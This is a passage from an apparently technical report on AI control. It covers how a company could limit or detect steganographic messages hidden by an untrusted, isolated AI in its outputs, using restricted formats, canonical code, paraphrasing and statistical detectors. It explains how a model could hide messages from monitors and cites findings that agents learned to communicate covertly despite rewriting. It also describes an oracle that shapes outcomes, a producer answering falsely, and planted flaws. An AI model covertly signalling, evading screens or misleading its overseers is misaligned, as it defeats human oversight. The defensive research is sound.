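The schemes above all need a receiver, and most need a secret shared between him and the sender. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* gives schemes for two parties who have never exchanged a secret. The sender hides the message with a key that the receiver has made public, and only the receiver's private key reveals it. A screener with unlimited computing power could defeat any such scheme, but a realistic one could have the public key and still detect nothing. So a producer without a shared secret isn't restricted to codes that a screener might guess. It still needs the public key, which an attacker could plant in its training data. Lin and colleagues trained a model to repeat a 100-character key, which was long enough to be a public key of some common types.

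The producer also has to carry out the cryptography, and the company has an advantage over Simmons's warden because it runs the sender. A language model only supplies probabilities, and separate software draws each token at random. Yan and Murawaki's method replaces the random draw with one determined by the message. If the company keeps control of the draw, the producer has to encode the message in the probabilities themselves, which means doing the cryptography inside the model. AISI notes that strong schemes usually need more sequential steps than a model performs in one pass, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them or whether training would reward it for doing so. AISI also cites experiments in which models developed ciphers spontaneously, though a cipher may be detectable. A producer that can run programs could use one to do the computation, but the company can log the programs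 it runs.

In other respects an AI suits the theory better than a human sender does. The proofs in the 2002 paper assume a perfect source of ordinary texts, one that can produce independent drafts from the same starting point, and the paper warns that a human writer may not be such a source. A language model can redraft a paragraph from the same point as often as its operator allows. Wang and Moulin thought generating cover texts from scratch was highly impractical because the texts' distributions are so complicated, but language models now do this routinely.

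The hardest condition for the screener to meet is having a supply of clean texts. Hopper's warden can draw as many as he likes before the game begins, but the company has only what the producer has written, and the producer may have been hiding messages all along. The producer could use "begin" and "start" equally often in everything it writes, and the screener would take this for its normal style. Its coded texts would then match its apparently clean ones, even if it made no effort to imitate human writers.

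Comparing the manual with human writing doesn't solve this. Yan and Murawaki note that their guarantee covers only the gap between the model's coded text and its ordinary text, while the gap between the model's text and the writing a warden expects depends on how good the model is. That second gap could expose a human spy who passes off a model's text as his own. It is little help in screening a known AI, whose writing would differ from a human's even with no message in it. Text from a trusted model has the same weakness as a reference, because two honest models also write differently. A screener can avoid the problem by testing what a suspected receiver gains from the text, or by rewriting the text, since neither requires knowing how the producer would write without a hidden message.

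## Restricting the languages and formats of outputs

A company that can't detect a coded message can still limit the message's length by deciding in advance which outputs it will release. If the producer may answer only yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit, whatever code the producer uses. But a company that wants a parser to install in a dozen products has to accept a looser format, which leaves more room for a message.

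### Counting the possible answers

Suppose the company releases a reply only if it matches one of N answers on a list. The receiver then can't learn more than log₂ N bits from the reply, because that is the maximum entropy of a choice among N answers, reached when all N are equally likely. This limit holds even if the producer knows exactly how the screen works, and it doesn't require clean texts for comparison.

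N has to count every outcome the receiver can tell apart. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) counts a blank answer as one of the options. A yes-or-no system that may also refuse has three answers and can carry up to 1.58 bits. If the receiver can also tell in which second of a minute the reply arrived, the three answers become 180 outcomes and the limit rises to 7.5 bits. The company can remove the timing bits by releasing every reply at a fixed time, and it can stop crashes and malformed replies from adding outcomes by replacing them with the same refusal.

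The information that a restricted format can carry adds up over many replies. A form with ten fields and four options in each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible versions, so it carries at most 20 bits. A thousand such forms carry up to 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, which is about a page of plain text. Whether that is too much depends on what the company wants to protect. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into 13 forms, while a one-terabyte copy of a model's weights would need 400 billion.

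These figures are upper limits, because the fields also have to contain useful answers. If each field has one right answer and the company will eventually learn what it was, the producer can send a message only by making mistakes. If two of the ten fields each have two equally good answers, the producer can send two bits in every form without making a mistake.

### From yes or no to free text

The table gives the ceiling for six formats, from tightest to loosest. The sizes are invented, and refusals would add a little to each.

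| Format | Example for the parser | Possible outputs | Most bits per output |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | Does this parser read past the end of a file? | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed menu | Which of 16 known types of bug does it have? | 16 | 4 |
| Form with typed fields | Ten fields with four options each | 4¹⁰ | 20 |
| Restricted grammar | A file format described in 200 symbols from a set of 32 | 32²⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
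| Small programming language | A program of 2,000 symbols from a set of 64 | 64²⁰⁰⁰ | 12,000 |
| Free text | 10,000 characters from a set of 95 | 95¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 65,700 |

Yes-or-no answers can add up to a whole program, so the company has to limit the number and kind of questions as well as the answers. An impatient engineer could ask "Is the first bit of the program a 1?", then ask about the second bit, and go on until he had the whole parser.

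A fixed menu limits the producer to choosing among bug types or designs that people have already listed. This works well for diagnosis and ranking, but the producer can't contribute new ideas.

A form can hold several answers while limiting each field to one type of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses typed fields to stop hidden instructions in emails and web pages from steering an AI agent. One model reads the untrusted text and may pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list to a second model, which chooses the agent's actions. In a shopping test, the first model turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the second model received the median scores. In a bug-fixing test, the second model received a bug category, file numbers and line numbers instead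 of the bug report. The attack success rate fell to zero in both tests and in a third with a calendar assistant.

Two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 combinations, so each review can pass on at most 6.9 bits. Restricting the type of an output doesn't always limit its capacity, because a long enough whole number can encode any file. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent attackers from spelling out instructions in them, and a screener worried about coded messages also has to cap the range and precision of every number. In their calendar assistant, the second model can't read the free-text description of a meeting, but the description still goes into the user's calendar, where it could carry a message to the user.

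Software can enforce a format while a model writes by blocking any token that would break the rules. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes format constraints from validity constraints, which build the possible answers into the format. Only validity constraints do much to limit what a model can hide, because an output can follow the format and still contain a whole document if its "answer" field accepts any text.

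With a restricted grammar, the producer can build longer outputs from approved symbols and rules. In the parser example, instead of writing code, it could describe the file format as four bytes giving a length, then that many bytes of text, then a date. The company's own software would turn the description into a parser, including the length checks. The producer could not plant the off-by-one check from the earlier example, but it could still describe the format wrongly. The method would also work only for file formats that the grammar can express.

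Some tasks need calculations that a format description can't express, such as converting dates between calendars. For these, the company can have the AI write in a small programming language that allows arithmetic, conditions and loops over lists of known length, but has no commands for opening files, using the network or looping without limit. A program in this language can't steal keys from an engineer's computer, and it always finishes. But five nested loops over 1,000 items take 10¹⁵ steps, so the company also needs to limit running time. The program can still contain a backdoor, such as a rule that accepts one particular malformed date.

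Free text is the least restricted format. Code in an ordinary language such as Python or C counts as free text here, because the programmer chooses the names and comments and the program can do almost anything the user running it can.

### What tight formats cost

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, judged that limiting an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out of isolation, but would severely reduce its usefulness. They call such a measure heavy containment, as distinct from light containment, which takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, and medium containment, which noticeably slows the work. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they predicted that developers in a competitive race would not adopt heavy measures, because anyone who did would fall behind.

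A strict format can also make a model's answers worse. Models often work out a problem by writing down intermediate steps. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) explains that a rigid format can force a small model to put those steps in fields not meant for them, so its output may be correctly formatted but wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Asking three models for JSON, a common text format for structured data, changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

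Stronger models lose less accuracy when their output format is restricted. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points on the same task. However, the larger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, so strong models can also lose accuracy on hard enough problems.

*The Format Tax* (2026) reports that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely before filling in the form. This remedy suits an isolated producer because the company can let it write at any length inside the isolated computer, then delete the reasoning and release only the form. The limit stays at 20 bits because N counts only the possible releases. If engineers read the reasoning to check the answer, though, they are reading free text again, and it could mislead them.

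### Canonical form for code

If the company needs ordinary code, it can still remove many of the producer's free choices by rewriting the code in a canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing each meaning. A trusted program does this in five steps:

1. It parses the code, which means working out its grammatical structure and storing it as a syntax tree. Spacing and most layout disappear at this point. It rejects code that it can't parse.
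2. It drops the comments. Python also lets programmers attach explanatory text to a function as an ordinary string, so the program has to remove those strings separately.
3. It renames the variables in order of appearance, as v1, v2 and so on. It can't freely rename functions that other software calls, so the company has to fix those names in advance.
4. It puts functions, imports and other parts into a fixed order wherever the order makes no difference. It also chooses one way to write equivalent expressions.
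5. It prints new code from the tree, always with the same layout.

For example, the producer might write:

```python
# Reject oversized records
def fits(size, limit):
    return limit >= size
```

The canonical version would be:

```python
def fits(v1, v2):
    return v1 <= v2
```

Twenty functions that work equally well in any order can be arranged in 20! ways, enough to encode 61 bits, and the fixed order in step 4 prevents the producer from hiding information this way. The program can sort the functions by their structure. It shouldn't sort them by name, because the producer could choose names that give the order it needs. The program must keep the original order where changing it would be unsafe, such as when one command relies on an earlier one.

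Reprinting also removes invisible characters, except inside quoted text, where the short list of permitted characters is still needed to keep them out. Reprinted code is harder to read because it loses the names and comments that help reviewers understand it, and a function full of variables called v1 to v40 is hard to maintain. The company can have somebody it trusts write new names and comments, but that takes time and requires the writer to understand the code.

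Canonical form doesn't remove choices in the program's logic. The producer may use a different algorithm, add a redundant check or split one function into two, and the printer will preserve that choice. No printer can remove all such choices, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. A planted flaw also survives, because it is part of the program's behavior, which the printer is designed to preserve.

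More restricted languages allow more complete canonical forms. For example, a rule that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no can be written in countless ways, but its behaviour fits in a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers, and every correct version gives the same table. If the company releases the table instead of the code, the producer can hide a message only in the rule's behaviour. That message can hold at most 1,024 bits, or none if the company has specified every answer.

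### Documents and numbers

Content disarm and reconstruction does for documents what reprinting does for code. The software identifies a file's real type, extracts the parts the company allows, such as text, tables and pictures, and builds a new file from them, without checking whether the original is malicious. It leaves out scripts, embedded files, metadata and anything it doesn't recognise. A spreadsheet may lose formulas that its users need, so the company has to choose between a more permissive rule and a less useful file.

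Flattening goes further by turning each page into an image. Dangerzone, a free program for opening suspicious documents, converts pages to raw pixels inside an isolated environment and then builds a new PDF from the pixels. The new file contains only pictures of the pages, so no working script carries over from the original. Users also lose links and working formulas, and they can search the text only if another program recognises the letters in the images.

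A flattened page can still carry a coded message in its words, its layout or the colours of its pictures. Babcock and colleagues warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* that an AI asked for images might use them to hide messages or to attack flaws in image-processing software. Re-encoding a picture guards against such attacks only if the re-encoder doesn't have the flaw, so the company should isolate the re-encoder too. Babcock and colleagues' later guidelines suggest adding noise to counter hidden messages. Reducing the number of colours and the resolution also helps, but a diagram has to stay legible to engineers, and the details they can see can still carry a message to a receiver.

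The extra digits of a number can also carry a message. Suppose the producer recommends that the parser stop waiting for a file after 31.4159265 seconds. Engineers don't need that much precision, and each free decimal digit can carry 3.32 bits. Rounding to whole seconds removes the seven digits after the decimal point, which could carry about 23 bits. If every whole number from 20 to 40 would work equally well, the producer still has 21 choices, which can carry 4.4 bits. Rounding to the nearest ten leaves three choices, or 1.6 bits. Coarser rounding eventually makes the number less useful, especially in a physical design where a fraction of a millimetre matters.

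### Making every program read the same thing

A format protects the company only if the screener's software and the engineers' software read the output the same way. For example, a JSON form might list the field "approved" twice, first as false and then as true. Some programs use the first value and others use the last, so the screener might release a form that the screener's software reads as "false" and the engineers' software reads as "true".

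Language-theoretic security aims to prevent this kind of mismatch. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed it around 2011, after noticing how many attacks exploit the code that reads a program's input. In their approach, the valid inputs form a formal language with a precise grammar, and a program checks the whole input against that grammar before any other code acts on it. The program rejects malformed input instead of trying to interpret it.

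The approach also favours the simplest grammar that meets the need. A program can check whether two parsers accept exactly the same inputs when the format is a simple pattern, such as a date or product code, but provably no program can do this in every case for grammars with unrestricted nesting. A company that chooses a richer format than it needs may therefore never be able to confirm that its screener and its other software accept the same inputs.

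The screener can reduce the risk further by releasing only a fresh copy generated from its own parse of the output, not the producer's original. In the JSON example, the copy would contain "approved" once, with the value that the screener parsed. The order of steps in canonical form matters for the same reason, since a company that checked the code and then released the original file would have gained little.

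Strict parsers reject many real documents that break the rules of their own formats but that users still expect to open. A company can more easily be strict with an AI than with its customers, because it can ask the AI again when an output doesn't fit. Checking an output against a grammar also doesn't show whether a valid message is true or a valid program is safe.

### Choosing among correct answers

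Even under these restrictions, the producer can still choose among outputs that are correct, valid and in canonical form. If 1,000 different parsers would satisfy the company equally, the choice among them can carry almost 10 bits. The company can eliminate this capacity only if the task has just one acceptable answer or if a trusted rule determines which acceptable answer is used.

Sometimes the company can rewrite the task so that it has only one answer. For example, it can ask for the shortest waiting time, in whole seconds, that passes a fixed set of tests, rather than for any waiting time that works. It can check the answer by running the tests for every shorter time. For a parser, the comparable request might be the shortest program that meets the specification, but checking that no shorter one exists would usually be infeasible. A proof that the parser is correct wouldn't help, since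 many different parsers can be proved correct.

A trusted random draw, which looks easier, removes a hidden message only if the list of candidates contains every acceptable output or if somebody other than the producer compiled it. Suppose the company asks the producer for 100 correct parsers and picks one at random. The producer could hide the same message in all 100, and the receiver would get it whichever one the company picked.

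A language model's word choices are a special case, because the company can control the random draw that picks each token. If the company fixes the seed (the starting value of the random-number generator), another computer with the same model can repeat the draw and check the result.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to an attacker who controls the server running a model and smuggles out its weights in ordinary replies. Small differences in computer arithmetic can change an honest result when a draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the attacker could use that tolerance to send less than 0.5% of the information they could send without the check. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes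 of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is given as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. At the lower rate, the check would take much less work to run.

This defence assumes a trusted model on an untrusted server, and the company has the opposite problem. Rinberg and colleagues note that their check doesn't protect against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its weights. A producer that encodes a message in its probabilities would pass the check, because the second computer would reproduce the same message.

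### Oracles and the danger in one bit

The idea of restricting an AI's answers is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracle AI, which affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a much tighter protocol, in which people would ask only questions that had two equally likely answers and that they could also answer without the AI. People could then check each answer, at least in principle, but they could not ask most of the questions they would want a superintelligent AI to answer.

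Armstrong and O'Rourke took a less restrictive approach. Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that people consider safe. If people can't write the list by hand, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. But nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be, and the estimate has to hold for an AI that may be much more persuasive than the people making the estimate.

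Short answers can also combine into a long one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask for the second half. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The same problem arises with a single oracle whose goals extend to its future answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that its only goal be the reward for its next answer. The company has no reliable way to confirm that about its producer. It can still limit the number of bits, because that limit doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

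Even a one-bit answer can do harm if people act on it. If the engineers ask whether a parser is safe to install and the producer falsely answers yes, the answer fits the format and contains no hidden message. A limit on capacity restricts how many things the producer can say, but the harm depends on what the company does with the answer. A false yes is far more dangerous if it makes the engineers skip a review than if it sends the parser to the next test.

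An accurate answer can still be harmful. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profits depend partly on an oracle's forecast. Each company makes 70% of what it would have made without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for matching the final result would do better to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A later check would find the forecast exactly right, even though the oracle had brought about the result.

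Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only in occasional rounds when nobody reads its answer and a machine scores it. Such an oracle gains no reward by influencing its readers, so it predicts 6. The method works only for questions that a machine can score later, and only if the reward is the AI's only goal. For less measurable questions, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then comparing the results. The company could do something similar with a menu of parser designs, though it would have to build two parsers to learn whether the producer's advice was good.

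## Rewriting text to destroy coded messages

The parser's manual has to be written in free text, which gives the producer thousands of choices of wording. Without first finding a message, the company can have a person or model it trusts rewrite the manual, replacing many of those choices.

### Active wardens

Postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens who reworded letters as well as deleting sentences. *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) recounts that they opened many soldiers' letters home and rewrote them to destroy any hidden message while keeping the open one. According to legend, one such letter drew the reply "Is father dead or deceased?", presumably because the censor had swapped one word for the other and the code depended on which was used. A reply like that lets the sender repair the message, but an isolated AI normally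 gets no replies unless one arrives through the company's own feedback or the training data for a later version.

Fisk and colleagues built an active warden in software for internet traffic in 2002. Data crosses a network in packets, whose headers contain some bits that serve no purpose and could hold a message. Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues explain in *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2018) that such a warden can set unused bits to zero and put some parts of the header in a fixed order. The warden may disturb the traffic as much as its legitimate users can tolerate, a limit Fisk and colleagues called minimum requisite fidelity. Rounding the parser's waiting time to whole seconds follows the same principle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies active wardens to the traffic of AI computing clusters,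 using a device that intercepts data, rewrites the free header fields and sends the data on.

If a warden's rules are fixed, two parties can send test messages to learn which carriers it leaves alone, then use those. Mazurczyk and colleagues therefore had their warden switch at random between subsets of its rules. Hidden transmissions took longer to complete, and the load on the processor was about the same. A simpler precaution for the company is never to show the producer the rewritten text.

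### Testing a paraphraser

A paraphraser is a trusted model that changes the wording of a text while keeping its meaning. Unlike setting a packet's padding bit to zero, rewriting a manual requires understanding the content, so a warden used to have to pay a person to do it.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, devised a way to measure how much of a hidden message survives. They were mainly worried about models that conceal steps of their own reasoning, but the test applies to any coded message in text. It has four steps:

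1. **Encode.** A program built on a language model receives a question and a random string of bits. It writes an answer with the bits hidden inside.
2. **Paraphrase.** A weaker model rewrites the answer.
3. **Decode.** Another program, which knows the code, tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. **Score.** A judge model compares the answers, before and after rewriting, with a reference answer.

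The last step checks that paraphrasing hasn't spoiled the answer, since a paraphraser could destroy every message by returning blank text. Encoding must not spoil the answer either, because noticeably bad answers would expose the producer.

In most of the experiments, GPT-4 hid the messages and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, rewrote the answers. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information and preserve it. They also tried a version that was given the original question and kept only what was relevant to it, which helps against crude codes. For example, one of the six coding schemes made each answer begin with the chatbot's supposed age, which stood for one of 64 messages. A paraphraser told to keep all the information should keep the age, but one given the question can drop it as irrelevant.

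The encoder and decoder could run any program and had agreed on the code beforehand, advantages that a real producer might lack. But people designed the schemes, and Roger and Greenblatt concede that a more advanced model might discover codes that people would not.

### Estimating the capacity that remains

Let *n* be the length of the message in bits and *f* the share of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. The estimate of capacity is

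C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

This treats every imperfect recovery as a complete loss, in which any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings is equally likely to be the true one. For an 8-bit message that comes through half the time, *n* = 8 and *f* = 0.5, so

C = 8 − 0.5 · log₂ 2 − 0.5 · log₂ 510 ≈ 8 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 3.0 bits

The result is about three bits, one less than half of eight, because the receiver doesn't know which messages came through. A decoder that guesses at random is right once in 256 tries, and the formula then gives zero.

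Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their estimate understates the true capacity. If the decoder always gets the first seven bits right and guesses the eighth, *f* is still 0.5 and the formula still gives 3.0 bits, although the receiver has learned seven. They tried two other estimates and report that the choice made little difference to their results. Still, a screener wants an upper limit on the capacity, and this estimate is too low to be one.

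### What the 2023 experiments found

With 2023 models, paraphrasing nearly always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Before paraphrasing, the answers that Llama 2, an open model, gave to open-ended questions had an average entropy of 783 bits, which is the most information a perfectly hidden message could carry.

Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is safe depends on how large the secret is. A 256-bit encryption key would need about 85 kilobytes of text, or about 34 pages of a manual, so a long manual could still contain one. A one-terabyte copy of a model's weights would need nearly 3 million gigabytes.

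Rewriting lowered the score of open-ended answers by 8%. The loss on maths questions was very small, but the judge there rated how good the working looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. In one published example, the original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, while the paraphrase gets 1/208. The paraphrase gives the correct product, but the paraphraser was supposed to preserve the original result and changed it without saying so.

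On the maths questions, the paraphraser's rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. They also scored better than explanations GPT-3.5 wrote itself with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. At the time, paraphrasing added about 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time.

Occasional lapses by the paraphraser can leak a lot if the messages are long. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect an *n*-bit string with probability *q*. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly *nq*(1 − *q*). For a 30-bit string and *q* = 0.5, that is 7.5 bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a second judge that penalised suspicious-looking answers, which ruled out the most blatant codes. A cautious encoder still got about 2 bits per answer past both. One question was a request for a password, and the password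 in the answer was the hidden message, which the paraphraser correctly copied unchanged.

These figures show what simple codes achieved against an untrained paraphraser three years ago, and they don't show the limit of what a current producer could do. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) reported that even with another model rewriting every message from the start, all three pairs of frontier AI agents tested this way learned to communicate covertly.

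### Messages in the meaning

A perfect paraphraser's output would depend on the original's meaning but not its wording. Two manuals with the same meaning would produce the same rewrites with the same probabilities, so the receiver could learn nothing from the producer's wording, however ingenious the code. But if the manuals differed in meaning, their rewrites would too, and the receiver could tell them apart.

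Suppose the manual illustrates a date field with an example, and any day of the year would do. The producer's choice of date can carry about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365). If it picks 14 March, every faithful paraphrase will contain 14 March. A rewriter could substitute another date, but that changes the content, and the rewriter must first determine that the exact date doesn't matter.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested this with six carriers. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and hide in each summary one bit recording whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model then read the summary separately and decided whether to accept the loan. The right decision always depended on nationality. They told one paraphraser to standardise the phrasing and keep every detail, and a more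 aggressive one to replace everything except the meaning.

The table shows how often the decision was right after each kind of rewriting. Without rewriting, the decision was always right, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| What carried the bit | Light rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|
| Headings in capitals or small letters | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
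| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented concerns | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser didn't even change the capitalization, which an automatic formatter would have standardized with no risk to the content. It makes sense to run such formatters first and use the model only for work that requires one. The 38% accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks, because a receiver who knew how the screen worked could reverse each reading and be right 62% of the time.

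Neither paraphraser had much effect on the last two carriers, because the message was part of the summary's content. This is consistent with the 2023 result, since one bit per summary is within the 2 bits per answer that Roger and Greenblatt allowed for. Here, one bit was enough to determine the whole decision.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content. A model that compared originals with rewrites flagged 16% of the summaries as degraded by the aggressive paraphraser, against 3% for the light one. Exact sums became vague, "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and in one summary annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount.

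Aggressive rewriting also shifted decisions towards acceptance. Anwar and colleagues gave ordinary summaries, with no coded messages in them, to a model that had been given no code. After aggressive rewriting, the model got slightly better at accepting good applications, but its accuracy on those it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The vaguer text had lost some of the figures that counted against the applicant. Rewriting a manual could remove its warnings in the same way.

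The researchers deliberately trained the model to use these codes, and loan summaries offer unusually many ways to slant a text. Anwar and colleagues therefore claim only that paraphrasing can fail, but that is enough reason not to assume a rewritten text is free of coded messages.

### A paraphraser trained to close the gap

All of these paraphrasers worked from written instructions. Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who may know its code than an equally able reader who does not. The texts were a model's notes on a series of coin flips, in which "Sun" or "East" meant heads and "Moon" or "West" meant tails. The notes were about 92% less useful to a model that had not learned the code.

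The training rewarded a small Qwen model when its paraphrase helped both readers equally, and penalised it when the reader who knew the code did worse than with the original notes. The trained model nearly eliminated the gap between the two readers. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for closing that gap, did not.

The successful paraphraser translated the code. Its penalty discouraged it from destroying the information, so it made the notes readable to the outsider. That helps someone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning, but the company's manual still contains the message, now in plain words. A screener has to read the translation and cut the message out before release.

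The company could instead train a paraphraser by rewarding it for reducing what the informed reader gains. Either kind of training needs a model that knows the code and a task on which the hidden information makes a measurable difference. The researchers had both in the coin experiment because they had created the code. A company that only suspects its producer of sending coded messages might use a copy of the producer as the informed reader, but the company would have to guess what the messages were about.

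### Who does the rewriting

The paraphraser reads text from a possible adversary, and that text may contain instructions meant for the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt left such attacks out of their test, reasoning that developers could train the paraphraser to resist them after the untrusted AI's training had ended. Until somebody has done that, a company should assume that the text can steer its paraphraser, and should give the paraphraser no tools or access to secrets.

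A paraphraser can also add signals. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Llama model with an induced preference for tigers was told to paraphrase a standard set of training texts without changing their meaning. A model trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference, even after filtering meant to remove any trace of it from the content. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports strong transmission for only two of five traits, and no person checked whether its paraphrases were faithful.

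In both experiments the preference came from the paraphraser, so neither shows that a producer's signal can survive a rewrite. But the results are a reason for the company not to use a copy of the producer as its paraphraser, especially if anyone might later train a model on the published text.

### Text that resists rewriting

Some artefacts are hard to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt distinguish cases where the paraphraser can't produce an alternative from cases where it doesn't understand the original well enough to change it. A large prime number in encryption software is an example of the first, since a paraphraser may well suspect that the choice of prime hides something but be unable to generate another. With code, the problem is usually a lack of understanding. Swapping two function calls may be harmless or may break the program, and telling which can require deep knowledge of the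 rest of the software.

The company can still put code into canonical form, which changes only what an automated tool can change safely. A trusted model could also rewrite the logic, but it might introduce bugs, so somebody would have to test the new version as thoroughly as the old one.

Proofs are easier to rewrite safely if they are formal, meaning that a program can check every step. The company can rewrite a formal proof and run the checker again. Often it doesn't need to release the proof at all, because it can check the proof inside the isolated computer and release only the result. Rewriting an informal proof is riskier, since a paraphraser that changes "every" to "some" may make the proof invalid.

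The rewrite must not change exact figures. A simple program can replace them with placeholders beforehand and restore them afterwards, which would prevent errors like the twelvefold one. This would also preserve any message in the figures, so the company still has to round them or recalculate them from sources it trusts. Contracts and other legal texts often depend on exact wording, which can carry a message in the same way. A lawyer can replace the producer's clauses with standard ones, but only where a standard clause exists.

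If a passage can't be rewritten, the screener can reject it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising a model for text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a well-known one would do, or a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. For code, they suggest coding standards that limit optional choices. An isolated AI can always try again, so the main drawback is losing answers that were unusual for a good reason.

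Rewriting does not remove a planted flaw. If a parser's length check is off by one, a faithful rewrite of the code will keep the error. If a manual recommends a risky setting, a faithful rewrite will still recommend it. To fix either, the rewriter would have to notice that the original is wrong, which is a reviewer's job.

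## Detecting coded messages from the statistics of a text

Rewriting takes effort and can damage a good manual, so the company may prefer to rewrite only texts that look suspicious. It needs a detector to find them. No detector can do better than guessing against a perfect code, but a poorly designed code changes the statistics of the text that carries it.

### How a detector works

Like many other screens, a text detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Building one takes three steps.

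The first step is to describe each text by a few numbers, called features. A trusted language model calculates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The average and variance of the logarithms of these probabilities are two features. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −1 and −3, which have an average of −1.75 and a variance of 0.69. If a code makes the writer replace the last token with one whose probability is 1/64, the average falls to −2.5 and the variance rises to 4.25. Another feature is how far this average differs from the average calculated with a second model.

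Next, the builder collects texts with and without coded messages, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The simplest common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Neural networks can learn their own features from the words instead. Finally, the builder chooses a threshold using texts that the classifier didn't see in training.

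### Three carriers and one detector

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, built such a detector, connected it to a rewriter and checked what still reached the receiver. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters each wrote 160 answers on ten topics. The researchers then tried to make three coded versions of every answer:

- **Token rank.** The code picks each token by its place in the model's list of likely next tokens, which carries one bit per token.
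- **Synonyms.** The code swaps a few words, which carries one to four bits per answer.
- **Invisible characters.** The code inserts eight bits before the final punctuation mark.

All three codes worked on 104 of the answers. The detector used 17 features, calculated with two small models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. Ten features described the token probabilities, five compared the two models, and two were about meaning, such as whether the answer addressed the question. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. The researchers tested the detector on each topic after training it on the other nine.

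Three policies were compared: treating every text, treating only those flagged at a sensitive threshold, and treating only those flagged at a strict threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate. Treatment meant deleting invisible characters if the scanner found any, and rewriting the text if it didn't. A message counted as broken if the receiver couldn't recover all of it.

| | AUROC | Treat everything | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
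|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token-rank messages broken | 0.986 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages broken | 0.725 | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible-character messages broken | 1.000 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean texts altered | – | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
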